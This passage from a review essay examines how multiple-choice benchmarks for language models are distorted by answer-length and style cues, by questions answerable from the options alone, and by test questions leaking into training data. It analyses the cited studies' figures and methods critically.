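Atabuzzaman and colleagues use the all-long questions as their baseline. But a long description also mentions more visible features, which helps a model recognize the bird, so comparisons with this baseline mix the effects of length and information. Comparing the second and third columns of scores is fairer, because the correct description is short in both and only the wrong ones get longer. In that comparison, GPT-4o loses 18 points and o4-mini loses 22. Claude Sonnet 4.5 loses none on the bird questions but 12 on photographs of dogs. Extra detail in a wrong description should make it easier to reject, although similar species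 share many features.

The effect is weaker when the model has better evidence about the answer. When the descriptions named the species, the difference between GPT-4o's scores in the last two columns fell from 48 points to 16. Blurring the photographs increased the same difference for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, from 67 points to 72.

To find out where the preference arises, the researchers examined the layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A language model processes its input through a series of layers, and normally only the last one produces an answer. The logit lens applies the model's final step to each layer's output, which shows the answer the model would give if it stopped there. On 200 bird questions with a short correct option, the early layers favored neither the correct option nor the longest wrong one. From layer 14 on, the longest wrong option had the higher average probability. The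 model's choice typically stopped changing at layer 24.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues conclude that the early layers contain enough visual evidence for the right answer and that late layers suppress it. The logit lens results show when the preference for length appears but are weak evidence for the rest of this claim, because an early layer that favors no option may not have computed the answer yet. The researchers also tested a rule that replaced the final answer with the early layers' answer when the two differed in a way related to length. Accuracy rose from 26.6% to 45.5% when the correct option was short, but fell from 93.4% to 24.7%, about chance level, when it was long. The rule helped in both cases only when the researchers specified in advance whether the correct option was short or long.

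### Nineteen rules from education

Length is only one of the things that exam writers check. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, used language models to apply 19 rules from a rubric for exam questions to samples from 12 benchmarks. Several rules target giveaways:

- Options should be similar in length and detail.
- They should avoid absolute words unless the statement really is absolute.
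- They should all fit the question grammatically.
- The correct option shouldn't repeat words from the question.
- It shouldn't combine elements that keep appearing in the distractors.

Other rules are about clarity. For example, the question should state the whole problem, and only one option should be correct. The rest include conventions such as listing numbers in order and avoiding "none of the above".

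The education researchers who developed the rubric consider a question unacceptable if it breaks two or more rules. By BenchMarker's count, 25% of SAT mathematics questions and 64% of MMLU questions do. Among the eight benchmarks that don't come from student exams, the share ranges from 77% to 100%.

These figures are probably too high. On benchmark questions, the best single model agreed with human annotators 82% of the time, while a program that always answered "no flaw" would have agreed 74% of the time. Mistakes also add up over 19 rules. If a judge had an independent 5% chance of wrongly reporting a violation of each rule, it would report two or more violations in about a quarter of perfect questions.

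Ten models averaged 75% on questions with two or more violations and 83% on the others. Models were less accurate on the flawed questions in all 11 benchmarks that contained both kinds. This is consistent with the evidence on length because the most common violations are unclear questions and implausible distractors, and confusing wording can lower a model's score. Different flaws also affected students' scores in opposite directions. Their scores were higher when the longest option was correct, but fell from 64% to 51% when the main idea was in the options instead of the question. A total count of flaws mixes errors that raise scores with errors that lower them, so it can't be used to correct a score.

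Removing the flawed questions also changed the ranking of the ten models. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third place to first, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from second to fourth. Removing the same number of questions at random changed the order less. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge for seven of the 19 rules, including the one on option length. If it tends to flag questions that it has trouble answering, removing them would improve its rank.

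Repairs can introduce new flaws. GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version of the HellaSwag benchmark, reduced the share of questions with unequal option lengths from 52% to 43%, but grammatical mismatches rose from 68% to 79%. MMLU-Pro made MMLU harder by adding distractors written by language models, but the share of questions with more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%. One question about a change in atomic number had the correct answer "zero" and a new "wrong" option, "does not change". Balepur and colleagues also asked three language models to fix flawed questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and each model added new errors to more than half of them. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) warns that even a successful repair only changes the question. Testers still have to check whether the scores have become more accurate.

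### Whether a shared cue cancels out

The cues left in FormationEval can distort comparisons between models, though Ermilov argues that comparisons remain valid because the cues affect all models equally. Suppose again that models guess whenever they don't know an answer. Two models that know 80% and 40% of the answers score 85% and 55% if they guess blindly. If both instead guess the longest option, and it is correct 43% of the time, they score 88.6% and 65.8%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 23 because the weaker model guesses more often. The order can change if only one model uses the cue. A model that knows 60% of the answers and picks the longest option when unsure scores 77%, ahead of a blind guesser that knows 65% and scores 74%.

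The experiments show that some models benefit more from these cues than others. Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 16 points below GPT-4o mini on MMLU's original questions, but 2 points above it when Zhao and colleagues lengthened every correct option. In MRI-Eval, the accuracy gap between questions with and without the cue was largest for Llama 3.3 70B, the model with the lowest overall score.

The cue probably distorts FormationEval scores only slightly. Llama 3.2 3B came last of 72 models with 57.6%. If it had picked the longest option whenever it didn't know the answer, it would have picked that option on about 86% of the questions, but no model did so on more than 47%. Under the same simple assumptions, even 47% would mean that the cue added less than 4 points to Llama's score. That is small compared with the full range of scores, from 57.6% to 99.8%, but it could affect the order of neighboring models,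 many of which are less than 4 points apart.

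## Choosing the right answer without reading the question

Options can give the answer away even when they are equally long and plainly worded. One ARC question asks which item would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat, and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine without seeing the question. According to its written reasoning, most of the other items belonged in a kitchen. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) replaced the car engine with a gas stove, and the model switched to the glass bottle, which was wrong.

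In a choices-only test, the evaluator deletes the question and asks the model to pick the most likely answer from the options. Choices-only accuracy is the percentage of items the model gets right. On a four-option test, it should be about 25% if the correct options don't differ systematically from the wrong ones.

A preference for one letter can also push a model's score above 25% if the answer key is unbalanced. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, ran the test on an exam for Ukrainian judges, where Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%. The model answered A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29% of the questions, so its letter preferences alone would have given it a score of 28.7%. Ovcharov subtracts the score expected from each model's letter preferences and treats only the remainder as information from the options.

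### Picking an answer and producing one

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that such shortcuts are built into the multiple-choice format. Let *A* be the set of all correct answers to a question *Q*. A model that has to write its own answer sees only *Q* and must produce a text in *A*. In a multiple-choice test, the model sees *Q*, one correct answer *a* and several distractors, and only has to tell *a* apart from the distractors.

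Picking the right answer from a list is often easier than producing it. Solving *x*³ + *x* = 130 from scratch takes some algebra or a search, but a student who sees the options 3, 4, 5 and 6 can try each one and find that 5 works. This still takes arithmetic. Elimination takes less, since a model that can reject three of the four options earns the point without knowing anything about the fourth. Picking the odd one out may take no knowledge of the subject, as in the car engine example.

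### Repairing TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, shows how hard such shortcuts are to remove. Its designers originally wanted models to write their own answers, and gave graders several reference answers per question, many of them paraphrases of one another. A multiple-choice version reused these answers, with one correct option and four or five incorrect ones. If three options say the same thing in different words, none of them can be the only correct answer, so a test-taker can rule out all three. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on this version with the questions hidden.

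TruthfulQA's creators had planned to use cloze scoring, which doesn't let a model compare the options. The flaw became serious when other people started showing models all the options at once. In response, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) introduced a version with two options per question: the correct answer and an incorrect one chosen by hand to express the misconception.

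They also argued that older scores were probably valid. If the extra options had been helping models, capable models should have done better on the old five-option version, but nearly all of them did better on the new two-option one. This argument is weak because the two versions have different chance levels. A model that can correctly answer 60% of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest scores 80% with two options and 68% with five. If odd-one-out reasoning raised its success on the remaining questions from 20% to 45% on the old version, it would score 78% there, which is 10 points too high but still below the 80% it scores on the new version.

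The new version's 790 answer pairs also contain surface cues to the correct answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) computed six surface features of each of the 1,580 answers, covering negation, hedging, length and vocabulary. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to label each answer as correct or incorrect from these features. It was right 68.9% of the time on pairs it had not trained on, against 50% for guessing. Without the count of negations, accuracy fell to 62.5%. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

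It is debatable whether this is a flaw. The questions are about common misconceptions, so "No" is often the right answer, as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge. But someone who knew only that the test was about misconceptions could use the same rule without knowing anything about them.

Classifiers trained on TruthfulQA learn to rely on these cues. The researchers assembled 131 questions whose false answers had the negations, hedging and extra length. A classifier built on Llama 3.2 3B and trained on TruthfulQA got 26.7% right, far worse than guessing. The researchers then removed the pairs that contributed most to the surface differences, which left 476, and a classifier trained on those got 45.0%, still no better than guessing. Removing the pairs kept the classifier from learning misleading cues but did not teach it to recognize truth.

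### Training a model on the options alone

Six features chosen by hand can't cover every cue. Chandak and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to predict the correct option from the options alone, without specifying which cues to use. They then tested it on questions not used in training. Where a benchmark had no separate training questions, they trained the model on a random half of the test questions and tested it on the other half.

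| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy without the question | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA, two options | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

MMMU-Pro's questions are about images, and the classifier was given neither the image nor the question. In HellaSwag, the task is to choose the best ending to a passage. GoldenSwag, its cleaned-up version, reduced the accuracy of models prompted with the endings alone, but the trained classifier did better on GoldenSwag than on the original.

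MMLU-Pro used distractors from GPT-4 Turbo to raise the number of options from four to ten, which should make guessing harder. The classifier's accuracy still rose slightly, and its chance-corrected score nearly doubled.

Machine-written distractors can have this effect because they share a style. In a ten-option question, GPT-4 Turbo wrote perhaps six of the options, all of them wrong. A classifier that learned only to recognize GPT-4 Turbo's phrasing could discard those six and guess among the other four, scoring 25% where chance is 10%. If it then did as well on those four as the other classifier did on MMLU, it would score 39%, close to the 41% that Chandak and colleagues measured. The real process is surely more complicated, and the two benchmarks don't contain the same questions, but the example shows how extra distractors can fail to make guessing harder.

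The correct option can still stand out when the same author writes all the options. YourBench, a tool that generates tests from documents, uses a language model to write the question, the correct answer and the distractors. The classifier scored 61% on YourBench's imitation of MMLU, compared with 39% on the original, which came largely from exams written for people. A model can write the correct option differently from the distractors, as GPT-5.2 did when it made the correct options in FormationEval too long.

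These percentages come from a classifier trained on many answered examples from the same benchmark, so they don't describe what a model does in an ordinary test. The classifier can learn from those examples that a certain turn of phrase usually marks a wrong answer. A model that is only prompted has no such examples and must rely on what it already learned about exams and the world. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B scored 41% after training but 23% when Chandak and colleagues only prompted it.

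The difference also explains an apparent conflict with *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, a study of 27 models and 15 benchmarks presented at ICML 2026. Given only the answer options, nearly all the models in that study scored lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU after correction for chance, whereas Chandak and colleagues' classifier scored higher on MMLU-Pro. The extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro seem to make guessing harder for a model that hasn't been trained on the benchmark and easier for one that has. A language model whose training data included the benchmark may have the same advantage, even if nobody intended it.

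The classifier's success can't all come from style either. Qwen3-4B learned facts during its general training, so it can often recognize a false statement in TruthfulQA without seeing the question.

### Filtering the questions

An obvious fix is to delete every question that a model can answer from the options alone. Ovcharov tried this on the judges' exam, a public collection of 11,990 four-option questions on Ukrainian law. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, saw only the options, in eight random orders, and averaged 38.3%. It got 1,419 questions right all eight times, while blind guessing would be expected to do so on less than one. Always picking the longest option scored only 27.8%, and searching Ukrainian legislation for the exact wording of the options scored 12.8%.

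Ovcharov then removed the questions that Haiku had answered correctly at least five times out of eight. On the 8,128 that remained, Haiku scored 20.4%. These are the results for some of the models on the filtered questions, again without seeing any of them:

| Model | Choices-only accuracy | Expected from letter preferences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | 26.5 points |
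| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | 24.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | 10.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | 8.1 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4% | 24.3% | 3.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | 0.5 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 points |

Of the 18 models Ovcharov tested besides Haiku, all but the top four in the table had a difference of 3.1 points or less. The filter had removed what Haiku could exploit, but the strongest models could exploit much more. A low choices-only score therefore shows only that the model tested, and others no better at guessing, can't reliably find the right answers from the choices alone. Ovcharov suspects that filtering with today's best models would fail against later ones, which is plausible but untested.

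Haiku's score is below chance because the filter kept the questions on which the option Haiku tended to pick was wrong. Ovcharov also tried rewriting the distractors, and accuracy fell to 16.8%. Like a score above chance, a score this low indicates biased options, because a test-taker could beat random guessing by learning to avoid the most plausible option.

Reordering the options doesn't stop models from finding the right answer without the question. Ovcharov showed models only the options from 400 filtered questions and moved the correct answer to each of the four positions in turn. A model that chose by position alone would average 25%, whichever position it preferred. Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly preferred the last position, scoring 12.2% with the correct answer at A and 65.0% at D, but it averaged about 36%. GPT-5.6 had almost no position preference and averaged about 50%.

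Some tests avoid the problem through their format. On LEXam, a set of law exam questions, the same procedure gave chance-level results. Its questions contain numbered statements, and the options are combinations such as "i and iii", which mean nothing without the question.

### Recalling facts and guessing the question

Not every choices-only success is cheating. One of the Ukrainian questions asks what children under 14 may do independently. The correct option says that a person can perform minor everyday transactions, and a distractor replaces "minor" with "various". A model that recognizes "minor everyday transactions" from the Civil Code can pick the correct option without the question, but it is using knowledge of the law, which the exam is supposed to test.

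Balepur and colleagues gave 12 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, with and without the question text. All the models scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Letting models reason before answering improved their accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when they saw only the options, and in 25 or 27 (the paper gives both figures) when they also saw the question. Longer reasoning by GPT-5 Mini raised its accuracy from the options alone only slightly.

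They then read 180 pieces of choices-only reasoning about ARC questions, 60 from each of three models, and found five strategies:

- recalling a fact, such as that living things need energy to survive
- rejecting options that are false, such as a food chain in which spiders eat grass
- noticing a pattern, such as that three of the options are non-renewable resources
- guessing what the missing question was and answering it
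- relying on a superficial cue, such as picking 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number

The researchers think only the last of these bypasses the skills that multiple-choice tests normally measure, and it was also associated with wrong answers. When a model guessed the missing question and then picked the correct option, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it picked a wrong option, the figures were 9% and 13%. Inferring a question from its answer options is a real ability, but not the one a science test is meant to measure.

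The main weakness of this evidence is that a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. In three checks, the models usually kept the answer they had given without reasoning, GPT-5 predicted their answers from the reasoning more than 90% of the time, and the reasoning mentioned cues that the researchers had planted, such as duplicate options. These results make it less likely that the reasoning was unrelated to the answer, but a model could still have picked an option for some other reason and invented a fitting question afterwards. Memorizing the options would produce similar results, and Balepur and colleagues can't rule that out, although no guessed question repeated the original word for word.

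The grouping also gives models too much credit. A model needs some knowledge to notice that three options are non-renewable resources, but picking the fourth for that reason doesn't show that it knows the answer to the question. The car engine example is similar and involves even less science.

Even so, the objection changes how choices-only accuracy should be read. A high score means the options contain some clue to the correct answer, but you have to look at the questions to find out whether that clue is a careless giveaway or the subject matter itself. BenchMarker, the auditing toolkit from Balepur and colleagues, checks this by prompting a model to answer from the options and guess the missing question. A second prompt then checks whether someone who could answer the guessed question could probably answer the real one.

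### How much the options add to a score

Choices-only accuracy also can't show how much of an ordinary score depends on the options. Chandak and colleagues point out that a model that can answer without the question may still use the question when it has it. Suppose a model can write the correct answer to 80 of 100 questions without seeing the options, and can pick the correct option for 40 of the 100 without seeing the question. If those 40 are all among the 80, the options add only lucky guesses to its score. If the 40 include the 20 questions it couldn't answer without the options, the options could raise its score to 100%.

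In Ovcharov's tests with the questions visible, Llama 3.3 70B scored 79.0% on a sample of the questions that the filter had removed and 54.0% on a sample of those it had kept. The options may have helped it with the removed questions, or those questions may cover better-known law. GPT-5.6 scored 96.0% on the removed questions and 95.8% on the kept ones, so any hints in the options made no visible difference to a model that already knew almost all the answers.

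The way to find out is to ask the same questions with and without options. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* compares several formats:

- The model sees the question and options together, then reasons and picks.
- It sees only the question, reasons and writes its own answer.
- It reasons about the question first, then sees the options and picks, either immediately or after more reasoning.
- It sees only the options, then reasons and picks.

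In some runs, "none of the above" also replaced one of the options, sometimes the correct one.

In the 2025 preprint of the study, models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they wrote their own answers. The gap was reportedly larger for reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 was an exception, because it scored 77.3% without options and could gain at most 23 points. Among reasoning models, size had no clear relation to the gain, and most of the models that gained the most had fewer than 32 billion parameters.

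Some of the gap comes from lucky guesses, which earn points on multiple-choice questions but not when a model writes its own answer. To adjust for this on four-option questions, the researchers multiplied the free-answer score by 0.75 and added 25 points. The adjustment raises o3's free-answer score from 77.3% to 83%, so seeing the options could add at most 17 points. Nearly every model still scored higher with the options visible than its adjusted free-answer score.

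Some of the remaining advantage comes from options that help a model correct a mistake. A model may calculate 41, see that 41 isn't listed and choose 43, the nearest option. When reasoning models got a question right with options but wrong without them, they had picked the option nearest to their own wrong answer about 23% of the time. For Gemma 3 12B, which doesn't reason in this way by default, the figure was 86%. The options helped most when models could reason about them. When models could reason only before seeing the options and then had to pick at once, their multiple-choice scores were a good guide to their free-answer performance.

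*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes the same effect in calculation problems. Models either chose an option or wrote a program to compute the answer. Accuracy with options, corrected for chance, was 12 to 27 points higher than accuracy with programs, even though the researchers had removed questions with faulty answer keys and accepted results within 20% of the right value. The added difficulty of writing a program can't explain the whole gap. In the clearest cases, models wrote that their result wasn't among the options and then picked the nearest one.

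Many multiple-choice questions are too vague to answer without their options, so Chandak and colleagues kept only those that human annotators judged specific enough and that had a single correct answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, 126 remained. Scores on these still fell by more than 20 points without options, and the best models reached 60%. If a model falls from 80% to 60%, lucky guesses explain about 7 of the 20 points, because a score of 80% on four-option questions is 73% after correction for chance. The other 13 points have to come from the options in some other way.

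Giving models answer options sometimes changes which one looks better. Chandak and colleagues compared 17 models on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro and found several significant changes in rank when the models had to write their own answers. On GPQA-Diamond, Llama 4 Scout fell considerably, while some of OpenAI's models rose. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models on the same 150 news questions with five options and with none. Accuracy was higher with options, by about 15% for GPT-5, but the ranking stayed the same. Rank changes are less likely among six models than among 17, and looking up news is a different task from answering hard science questions.

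*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that answer options often made reasoning models worse at theory-of-mind tasks, which ask what a person in a story believes or intends. The models tended to match their reasoning to the options, and well-chosen wrong options misled them. In formal reasoning, such as mathematics, options often helped because a model could check each one.

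## Test questions that leak into training data

A model can also pick the right answer because the question was in its training data. Developers train language models on huge collections of web text, and many benchmarks are on the web. The presence of test questions or answers in training data is called contamination.

It happens in several ways. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four:

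- Web crawlers collect the benchmark's own files.
- They also collect blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that discuss the questions.
- Developers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, and that set contains questions like those in the benchmark.
- Some developers add test questions on purpose to raise their scores.

Exact copies of test questions are the easiest leaks to find. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) found 27.7% of MMLU's questions, 16.2% of MMLU-Pro's and 32.6% of ARC-Challenge's in DCLM-baseline, an open collection of web text for training models. A match doesn't show that the correct answer appeared with the question, or that a model trained on the text remembers it.

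Developers try to delete training documents that share long strings of text with a test, but this misses reworded versions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, items that are worded differently from a test question but teach a model enough to solve it. Every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, had at least one, as did 76% of the competition problems in their CodeForces set. They then tried filters that several developers have described, including those for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. One of Olmo 3's training sets also contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team reported results. The team has since fixed this.

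The MBPP figure is less worrying than it sounds. One of the duplicates is a function that flattens a nested list, a standard programming exercise that any large collection of code is likely to include. A model that learned from it can flatten lists, which is the skill the question tests.

### How much a leak raises the score

Suppose a model would answer a share *p* of the questions without any leak, a share *c* of the questions leaked, and the model recalls the answers to a share *r* of the leaked questions that it would otherwise miss. If leaked questions are no easier than the rest,

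score = *p* + *c* × *r* × (1 − *p*)

When *p* is 60%, *c* is 28% and *r* is 50%, the leak adds 5.6 points. If *p* rises to 90% and the others stay the same, it adds only 1.4 points. Searching the training data gives an estimate of *c* but not of *r*.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured how much leaked answers raise accuracy. Each of its 2,048 small programming tasks had a missing value and four options for filling it in. The right option depended on a private list, so a model could not work it out. Singh trained two versions of each model, gave each version the answers to a different half of the tasks, and compared them on the same tasks. Each answer appeared 32 times in each of two formats. Accuracy was about 25% without the answers and between 28% and 36% with them, a gain of 3.2 to 10.7 points. The gain was about the same when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points when the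 tasks had a different structure.

A model can be trained on an answer dozens of times and still usually fail to use it. When the training does give it an advantage, rewording the question doesn't reliably remove that advantage. The sizes of these effects don't carry over to other models, because they depend on how strongly Singh applied the added training, which varied between experiments.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a test in which researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of every question in six real benchmarks. This model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for a version trained on 15,000 ordinary examples. It still got only 40% on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems. A third version, trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples and no test questions, averaged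 61.2%.

### Practice with the format

A model can also raise its test score by practicing on many similar questions, without seeing any from the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models, which have not yet been trained as chatbots. With equal training computation, models from after November 2023 scored 7.3 points higher on MMLU than older ones. The researchers then trained all the models on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests. The table gives the difference between newer and older models in points.

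| Test | Cloze scoring | Lettered options | Lettered options after the same practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

They conclude that the newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions, not more knowledgeable. The last column is the best evidence for this. If the newer models had memorized MMLU, the older ones could not have caught up by practicing on other questions. The cloze results are weaker evidence, because a model that had memorized only the correct letters would also lose its advantage without the letters.

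Training a model on the kind of task a benchmark uses is legitimate. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose fine-tuning every model on the same task data before the test, rather than banning such training.

Training on leaked questions sometimes improves a model's accuracy on other questions from the same benchmark but not on related tests. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Its accuracy rose from 66.0% to 87.9% on that half and to 87.3% on the other half, which it had not seen. It didn't improve on a related test with detective stories, though its accuracy there was already close to chance. They call this shallow generalization. On MBPP, by contrast, training on exact copies raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the copied half and 2.4 on the other.

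Spiesberger and colleagues also tried fewer duplicates, with four reworded versions of each of 125 MuSR questions among 10,000 training examples. Three models then scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than versions trained without the duplicates. The researchers call this number of duplicates realistic, but they estimated it from MBPP, whose simple problems have many duplicates. They found no duplicates of MuSR questions in the Olmo 3 data they searched.

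### Whether leaks explain choices-only success

Models can often pick the correct option without seeing the question, by using their knowledge, stylistic cues or a good guess at the question. Cao, Pan and colleagues argue in *Does Question Really Matter?* (2026) that contamination is the main cause. They tested 17 open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters on MMLU, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, the elementary science test OpenBookQA and two Chinese exam collections, CMMLU and C-Eval. Given only the options, most models did much better than chance. Qwen2-72B reached 48.8% on MMLU, and InternLM-2.5-7B reached 74.9% on HellaSwag.

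With the questions removed, shuffling the answer options made almost no difference. But when Cao and colleagues swapped in wrong options from other questions, Qwen2-72B's accuracy on MMLU fell to 35.3%. They suspected that models had memorized particular sets of options. The result fits other explanations just as well, because a model also needs the original wrong options to guess the missing question or find the odd one out.

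The researchers then leaked questions on purpose by training base models on more and more of a benchmark. Before this training, the models had scored near chance when shown only the answer choices. Their choices-only accuracy rose with the number of leaked questions, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.99. This result was close to guaranteed, since the researchers tested the models on the same benchmark they had trained them on.

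Comparing leaked subjects with a control group is more informative. After LLaMA-2-7B was trained on 15 MMLU subjects, its accuracy when shown only the answer choices rose from 30.8% to 63.1% on those subjects and from 27.7% to 36.5% on 15 others. On CMMLU, LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy rose from 33.3% to 62.9% on the leaked subjects and from 32.0% to 34.4% on the others.

The experiment shows that a leak can cause choices-only success, but not that leaks caused it in the 17 models, because nobody measured what those models were trained on. The 9-point rise on unseen MMLU subjects also means LLaMA-2-7B learned something general about the options. Its score of 36.5% is close to the 39% that Chandak and colleagues' classifier reached on MMLU questions it had not trained on.

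Cao and colleagues turned the idea into a detection method called OPD. It shows a model the options alone in four random orders and flags the question as leaked if the model is right at least *T* times. They tried it on LLaMA-2-7B after training it on 5,000 HellaSwag questions, with 5,000 MMLU questions as the clean set. With *T* = 2, OPD flagged 84.7% of the leaked questions, and 76.4% of the questions it flagged had really leaked. These figures imply that it also flagged about 26% of the clean questions, which is the rate that blind guessing would produce:

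1 − 0.75⁴ − 4 × 0.25 × 0.75³ = 0.26

With *T* = 4, 92.1% of the flagged questions had leaked, but OPD found only 58.3% of the leaks.

A bigger problem is that all the leaked questions came from one benchmark and all the clean ones from another. HellaSwag's options reveal so much about the correct answer that Chandak and colleagues' classifier got 87% right on unseen questions. OPD might therefore have flagged HellaSwag questions that the model had never seen. A fair test would have split one benchmark into leaked and clean halves.

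The researchers also used OPD, with *T* = 2, to remove questions that any of the 17 models could answer without seeing them. Qwen2-72B's ordinary MMLU score fell from 82.7% to 70.2%, and the average on HellaSwag fell by 22.8 points. Because the threshold is so low, the filter removes many questions that a model guessed correctly by luck. If 17 models guessed blindly and independently, fewer than 1% of the questions would remain. Real models tend to make the same guesses, so more questions remain, but C-Eval had too few left to use. Scores would fall even without a leak, because the filter removes questions that are easy for models to guess.

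### Fresh questions that match the old ones

A more direct way to estimate inflation is to write new questions with the same subject, style and difficulty. A model that only remembers answers should do worse on them:

old score − new score = inflation − (difficulty of old − difficulty of new)

The best-known early check for leaked test questions is GSM1k, a set of problems that researchers at Scale AI wrote in 2024 to match the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Several models did clearly worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets.

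Anthropic describes a newer example in its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview. CharXiv Reasoning is a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, and Anthropic found most of the questions and answers in the model's training data. It rewrote 100 items so that the correct answer changed, for instance by asking for the second-lowest line instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the new versions. Anthropic concluded that contamination was unlikely to have raised the original scores much. That is reasonable, but since all three models improved, the new questions may be slightly easier, which could hide a small effect of contamination. With only 100 items, random error is also several points.

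When test questions are rewritten, it is important to change the answers too. Singh's paraphrased tasks kept the old answers, and the leak still raised scores. But even new answers can't reveal shallow generalization. Olmo 3 did equally well on the copied and uncopied halves of MuSR, so a matching test would have shown no gap even though the score had risen by 21 points. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting results on a different test of the same ability. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) points out that a recent publication date isn't enough to show that a test is clean.

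When nobody can write matching questions, an evaluator may still be able to put an upper limit on how much leaked answers raised a score. BrowseComp asks for facts that are hard to find online, and some of its answers have leaked. Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with web search and 24.0% without tools or extended thinking. Some of its correct answers in the second test came from long deductions, so Anthropic considers the model's 15.1% accuracy among short responses a better upper limit on memorization.

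### Benchmarks that developers stopped using

Anthropic left MMMU-Pro out of the same report. It had found many of the test's images in the training data and could write equivalent versions of only a few questions.

SWE-bench Verified, a more prominent case, contains 500 problems from open-source software and uses hidden tests to check whether a model has fixed them. OpenAI published it in 2024 and stopped reporting results on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as one of two reasons. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, and the model, in its reasoning, recalled the parameter from a later version of the software.

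OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. In one case Gemini needed only the task's ID. This is strong evidence that the tasks had leaked, but OpenAI gave no estimate of how many points the leak added to the models' scores.

The other reason was faulty tests. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model could not reliably solve and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Many of these rejected correct solutions. Two months later Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, failing only about 30 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have memorized what the tests required or become better at guessing them.

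Anthropic also saw signs of memorization but disagrees about how much it matters. It had a Claude model compare each solution with the original fix and estimate the probability that the solution was memorized. Removing the suspicious tasks shrank three SWE-bench tests by 8% to 15% and reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. With all tasks included, the lead on SWE-bench Verified was 13 points. This supports Anthropic's claim that the newer model had improved, but it is weaker evidence that the 93.9% score is accurate. The check mainly looks for copied code and comments, so it could miss a model that remembers what the tests require and writes its own code.

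OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because its probing had found fewer and milder leaks there. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were faulty.

### Public and private tests of dangerous knowledge

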